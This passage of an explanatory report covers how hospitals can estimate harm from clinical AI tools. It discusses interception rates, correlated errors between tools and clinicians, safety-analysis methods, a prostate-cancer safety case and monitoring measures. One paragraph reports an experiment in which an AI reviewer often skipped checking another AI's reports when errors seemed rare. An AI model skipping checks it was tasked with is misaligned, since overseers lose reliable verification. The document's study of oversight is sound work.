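The formula can also help a hospital decide what to improve. In 10,000 visits, lowering the harmful-output rate by one percentage point would keep 58 harmful recommendations out of the record, while raising the interception rate by one point would keep out only 8. Srivastava and Sah derive the general rule of spending wherever the next dollar reduces expected loss most. Improving the model may therefore be the better investment here, unless raising interception by a point costs less than about a seventh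 as much as lowering the harmful-output rate by a point.

These comparisons assume that changing one rate leaves the others unchanged, but clinicians may check less carefully when a tool improves. Having clinicians intercept more errors may also prevent less harm than the table suggests, if the pharmacist would have caught those errors anyway.

According to Gaube and colleagues, the effectiveness of oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Suppose clinicians could detect 70% of harmful outputs from the information in front of them, notice 75% of those, and act in time on 80% of the ones they notice. They would intercept 42% of harmful outputs. Training that made them notice every detectable error would raise this only to 56%. To do better, the hospital would have to give them more information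 or make it easier to act.

### When two checkers miss the same cases

The redundancy argument for clinician review used a head CT tool that misses 5% of bleeds and a radiologist who misses 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 0.5% of bleeds, or one in 200. If their errors are correlated, the formula needs an extra term:

probability that both miss = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here p and q are the two miss rates, and r is the correlation between the misses, which is zero when the misses are unrelated. The whole extra term is the covariance.

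| Correlation | Bleeds that both miss, per 1,000 | Share of the tool's misses that the radiologist catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 0% |

A correlation of 0.1 looks negligible, but it more than doubles the number of bleeds that get past both.

The tool's and the radiologist's errors can be correlated even if the radiologist never sees the tool's output. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) attributes this to some cases being harder for both. Suppose 90% of bleeds are large, and the tool misses 2% of these and the radiologist 6%. The other 10% are small, and the tool misses 32% of these and the radiologist 46%. Their overall miss rates are still 5% and 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, 1.6% of all bleeds are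 missed by both, about three times the 0.5% found by multiplying the overall rates, because nearly all the shared misses are small bleeds.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals test how often clinicians and a language model are wrong on the same cases before adopting the model. Clinicians would diagnose a set of local cases without AI, the model would receive the same information, and evaluators would count how often each was wrong alone and how often both were wrong. The paper notes that software engineers had the same problem with overlapping errors in the 1980s. In one experiment, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

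In one hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so the 1.5% overlap is 2.1 times as high as expected. Even so, the correlation between clinician and model errors is only about 0.10.

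This test requires a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times the level expected from independence. At the error rates in their example, a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. If experts needed five minutes to settle the right answer for each case, 20,000 cases would take nearly 1,700 hours. A single hospital could more realistically look for a large overlap than prove there is none.

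### When the tool changes the reader

Once a radiologist can see the tool's output, treating them as two separate checkers no longer works. Strigini and colleagues therefore give the reader two miss rates, one for when the tool is right and one for when it is wrong:

reader's overall miss rate = miss rate when the tool is right + (tool's miss rate × gap between the reader's two miss rates)

They illustrate this for mammograms with invented but realistic figures. The analyst applies the formula to each kind of cancer separately, then averages the results.

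| Cancers | Share in practice | Tool misses | Reader misses when the tool is right | Reader misses when the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

The reader misses 18.9% of cancers overall. If the developer cuts the tool's misses on easy cancers tenfold, this rate falls only to 18.7%. Difficult cancers are much rarer, but the reader depends on the tool far more for them, so the same improvement there lowers the rate to 17.1%. Even a flawless tool would leave the rate at 16.6% unless the reader also improved.

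The same figures show how a trial's mix of cases can distort its results. If difficult cancers make up 20% of a trial's cases instead of 10%, the reader misses 23.5% overall. Researchers often include extra cancers because fewer than 1% of women who attend screening have one, and a study with a natural mix would take too long. They can correct for the different mix if they report results for each kind of case, but not for any change in how carefully people read when cancers are common.

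A large gap does not prove that the tool influenced the reader. Strigini and colleagues warn that a gap can also arise when a group of cases mixes easy ones, which the tool and the reader both usually get right, with hard ones, which both usually get wrong. In the example of large and small bleeds, the radiologist never saw the tool's output but missed about 32% of the bleeds that the tool missed and 9% of those it found.

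An average can also hide opposite effects. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed readings of 180 mammograms by 50 professionals with and without computer support, and warned that common assessment methods may miss cases where the computer makes decisions worse. If a tool helps readers find ten more easy cancers but leads them to miss ten difficult ones, the average effect is zero, even though the missed cancers are harder to catch later.

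### Adding the benefits

A risk estimate that counts only harmful outputs would make any useful tool look worse than no tool. To compare care with and without AI, the analyst also has to count the mistakes that the tool helped clinicians correct:

net benefit = (visits with a risk reduced × average harm avoided) − (visits with harmful advice kept × average harm caused)

In the Kenyan audit, clinicians removed or reduced a risk in 118 visits after seeing the AI's advice and kept harmful advice in 67. If each visit counts equally, the net benefit is 51 visits, or about 35 per 1,000. The net benefit is 42 visits if we count only the 67 in which clinicians removed a risk completely and the 25 in which they fully adopted harmful advice.

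Counting visits equally is a strong assumption. The net benefit would disappear if harmful advice did, on average, more than 1.8 times as much damage as clinicians prevented when they reduced a risk. Nobody has measured this ratio. The audit also had no comparison group, so some of the harm and benefit in these totals might have occurred without the AI.

A general warning about AI, like the stern one in the earlier example, would reduce both totals. If it made clinicians half as likely to follow any advice, it would also halve the net benefit.

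Penda might gain more by getting clinicians to use good advice than by intercepting bad advice. In 362 visits, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan although the AI had given helpful guidance. If they had acted on that guidance in a quarter of those visits, they would have reduced a risk in about 90 more visits, whereas intercepting all the bad advice would have protected 67.

### Methods for mapping the path

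The four rates describe one route to harm. Safety engineers have several methods for finding others, some of which do not produce probabilities.

| Method | What the analyst draws | Gives a probability? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree | What could follow from one event, such as a missed bleed | Yes | Handles loops and changes over time poorly |
| Fault tree | What could lead to one outcome, such as late treatment | Yes | An analyst can easily overlook shared causes |
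| Bayesian network | Links between variables such as staffing, attention and delay | Yes | Needs data or expert guesses for every link |
| Bow-tie | Causes on the left, consequences on the right, barriers in between | Not usually | Strong and weak barriers look alike |
| Human reliability analysis | The steps of a task and the possible mistakes at each | Sometimes | Often treats human errors as separate from the tool's |
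| FRAM | How everyday activities depend on each other | Not usually | Hard to turn into a risk estimate |
| STPA | Who controls what, and what feedback they receive | No | Does not show which hazards are most likely |

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks for AI in general. In clinical terms, the four-rate formula is one path through an event tree. Other paths would include, for example, a patient who recovers even though nobody caught the error.

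A Bayesian network is better at handling causes that affect several safeguards at once. Suppose a duty radiologist and a backup each fail to answer in time on 20% of nights. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on 4% of nights. But suppose one night in five is short-staffed, and each fails on 60% of those nights and 10% of the others. Each still fails on 20% of nights, but both now fail on 8%. An investigator can also use the network in reverse. If both failed last night, there is a 90% chance that the department was short-staffed. This is one way to include the organisation of work in a risk estimate, though the hospital would have to record its staffing and response times to get the figures.

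Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, used a bow-tie diagram to map the causes and consequences of automation bias. They propose preventive measures for developers to take during design, and measures to limit the damage once hospitals are using the tool. They leave measuring the effect of these safeguards to future research. A manager could use such a diagram to find causes that a hospital has no safeguard against. But it would not show how well each safeguard works, because a training course and a locked prescription screen would each appear as one box, even if the screen stopped nearly every error and the course stopped almost none.

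Human reliability analysis looks at the task in more detail. In one version, SHERPA, the analyst breaks a job into steps and considers what a person could do wrong at each, what would follow, and whether anyone could recover from it. In some other versions, the analyst also assigns a probability to each mistake. Strigini and colleagues point out that most such methods do not focus on whether people and machines fail on the same cases, so an analyst who multiplies the resulting probabilities may overestimate the protection.

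Analysts using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) start from how staff normally work and examine how ordinary variations might combine. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy in York used it alongside SHERPA and an NHS safety method to study automated drug infusion in intensive care. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, one aim was to find out how well existing safety methods can evaluate highly automated infusion.

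*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* describes how nurses, doctors, pharmacists and specialists in safety, IT and human factors helped analyse existing infusion practice, including how staff cope with conflicting rules, competing goals and too little capacity. In the earlier example of the nurse who starts insulin on a doctor's verbal order, SHERPA would probably record the missing written order as an error, whereas FRAM would also show that the nurse was preventing a delay. Neither method would measure how many patients verbal orders help or injure.

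System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, identifies actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could happen. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including a Dutch tool, still in development, that predicts late-onset sepsis in premature babies so that clinicians can start tests earlier.

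For a tool like this, an unsafe action might be a clinician's failure to order a blood test after a correct warning because the baby still looks well. The analyst would then look for possible causes. For example, clinicians might wrongly believe that most warnings are false because nobody tells them how many earlier ones proved right. The remedy would be to give them that feedback. Analysts can also use STPA to identify danger when every part works as designed, such as when a correct warning arrives during a handover, but they cannot use it to determine how often this happens. For the sepsis tool, Rismani and colleagues relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the tool's developers, so they may have missed what ward staff would have told them.

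### A safety case for a prostate cancer tool

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) combined several of these methods to study the use of the Paige Prostate Suite at an NHS hospital. The software marks suspected cancer on digital biopsy images and grades it. Two of the seven authors worked for Paige. The team traced how images and results moved through the hospital, and asked at each step what would happen if information was missing, unwanted, late or incorrect. They identified eight hazards, including a missed cancer, a false alarm and a marker that points to healthy tissue.

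Some risks came from the hospital's own arrangements. The hospital did not want Paige's system to have direct access to patients' identities, so hospital computers removed them before sending images and matched the results to patients afterwards. A mismatch could give one patient another's result. The hospital's IT staff reduced this risk by creating a unique link for each patient. A manufacturer could not have foreseen this hazard by testing the software alone.

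Jia and colleagues rated each hazard on three levels of probability and four of severity. A missed cancer had low probability and the highest severity, which gave it a moderate overall risk. However, they rated the probability that the software would make a mistake, not the probability that a patient would be injured. They justify this partly by stating that "clinicians are highly effective at preventing harm from reaching patients". They did not measure how effective clinicians are, and they list this as a limitation.

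Leaving clinicians out of the probability is cautious, because it gives them no credit for catching errors. However, the severity ratings still depend on clinicians catching them. The team rated the severity of a marker on healthy tissue as negligible because, in their experience so far, pathologists still found the cancer elsewhere on the slide. In an earlier study, before Paige added a map showing all the suspicious tissue, one pathologist changed a correct cancer diagnosis to benign after seeing such a marker. Jia and colleagues accept that they would have to raise the rating if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the tissue. Readers of a safety case should therefore check both the severity and probability ratings for assumptions about clinicians.

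The hospital also takes several slides from each patient, so an error on one need not lead to a wrong diagnosis. However, the same difficulty can affect every slide, because a tumour that is small or unusual in one sample may be just as hard to recognise in the next.

The published safety argument is unfinished. It lists the claims that must hold for the risks to be under control, such as that testing, training and instructions adequately control the risk of missed cancers, but leaves the evidence for them to the wider evaluation and local safety teams.

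### Measures for live care

A hospital can estimate some of these rates while staff use a tool. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest measures such as how often clinicians agree with wrong output, how often they override the tool, how long they spend checking, and how many outputs remain unresolved, though each of these measures can be misleading.

The rate at which clinicians accept outputs known to be wrong is the closest measure of the clinician miss rate, but it is hard to know which outputs were wrong. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors. Clinicians reject and report 40 of them and accept the other 60, of which only 10 are later discovered. Clinicians then appear to have accepted 20% of the 50 known errors, when they actually accepted 60% of all 100. A hospital can reduce this bias by having experts review a random sample of all outputs. Jia and colleagues propose keeping both the AI's and the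 pathologist's diagnoses for regular audits, and recording the reasons for any disagreement. Even then, a clinician who accepted a wrong output did not necessarily defer to the tool, since they might have made the same mistake alone.

An override rate is easy to collect but is a poor measure of safety by itself, because a low rate can mean either that the tool is good or that clinicians are not paying attention.

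| In 1,000 outputs | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 18 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 12 | 20 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 90 |

A reviewer could tell the departments apart by checking 100 accepted outputs from each. About nine would be wrong in Department B and probably none in Department A.

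Time spent checking is ambiguous for a similar reason. A pathologist may need only ten seconds to recognise an obvious cancer, and a long reading time may just reflect an interruption. Average times also don't show how clinicians divide their attention between cases. A radiologist who spends ten seconds on each of nine easy scans and five minutes on a difficult one has the same average, 39 seconds, as one who spends 39 seconds on every scan.

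Short checks can be a sensible response to rare errors. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial reports written by another AI. According to the instructions, checking all nine lines took 27 minutes and a missed error counted as a loss of ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of reports contained an error. In 96% of reviews, the AI checked either nothing or everything, and it switched from nothing to everything at an error rate between 2% and 5%. People may behave differently, and there is no agreed way to express the harm of a brain injury in minutes. But the experiment shows that a reviewer who doesn't check may be following the incentives rather than being careless.

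The share of alerts that go unanswered depends partly on whether the software repeats alerts for the same patient. If 100 patients each trigger four alerts and staff respond once to each of 60 patients, they have answered 15% of alerts. If the hospital then silences the repeats, the same responses amount to 60%. Staff may also go straight to the bedside without clicking on the alert, so an unanswered alert does not always mean a neglected patient.

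A rise in reported near misses is hard to interpret because the tool may be making more errors, clinicians may be catching more of them, or staff may feel safer reporting them. Dividing by exposure helps, but the hospital has to choose what counts as exposure. If Penda's staff had reported ten near misses during the audit period, the rate would have been 2.7 per 10,000 visits in which clinicians used the tool, but 1.3 per 10,000 visits overall. The choice matters most when use is growing, because near misses per clinic visit would rise even if the tool became no more dangerous.

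A tool's error rate can fall even as more of its errors go uncaught. Amoei and colleagues warn of "complementarity drift", in which a model becomes more accurate on average but its remaining errors shift towards cases that clinicians also get wrong. In their example, the model was wrong in 7.5% of cases, and the model and clinician were both wrong in 1.5%. If an update cut the model's errors to 5% but raised the shared errors to 3%, a dashboard would show an improvement in the model's accuracy even though shared errors had doubled. Amoei and colleagues recommend tracking shared errors over time and repeating the audit after any material update.

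A hospital can avoid the problem of unknown errors by planting test cases for which it already knows the right answer. It could add old scans with known bleeds to the reading list, remove the tool's flags, and measure how long staff take to open each scan and report the bleed. Unlike a laboratory experiment, this would also test the effects of staffing, queues and interruptions. The hospital would have to use fictitious patient records and remove each case before anyone acted on it, and the tests would take some time away from real patients.

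The result still depends on which cases the hospital plants. Obvious bleeds would make the department look safer than it is, and staff who learn to recognise test cases may treat them differently. Planting errors at a realistic rate also makes a precise estimate slow to obtain. If staff catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated interception rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. If the tool normally makes one error in 200 outputs, planting 50 errors at that rate would take 10,000 outputs. Planting them more often would be faster, but staff who meet errors more often may start looking for them.
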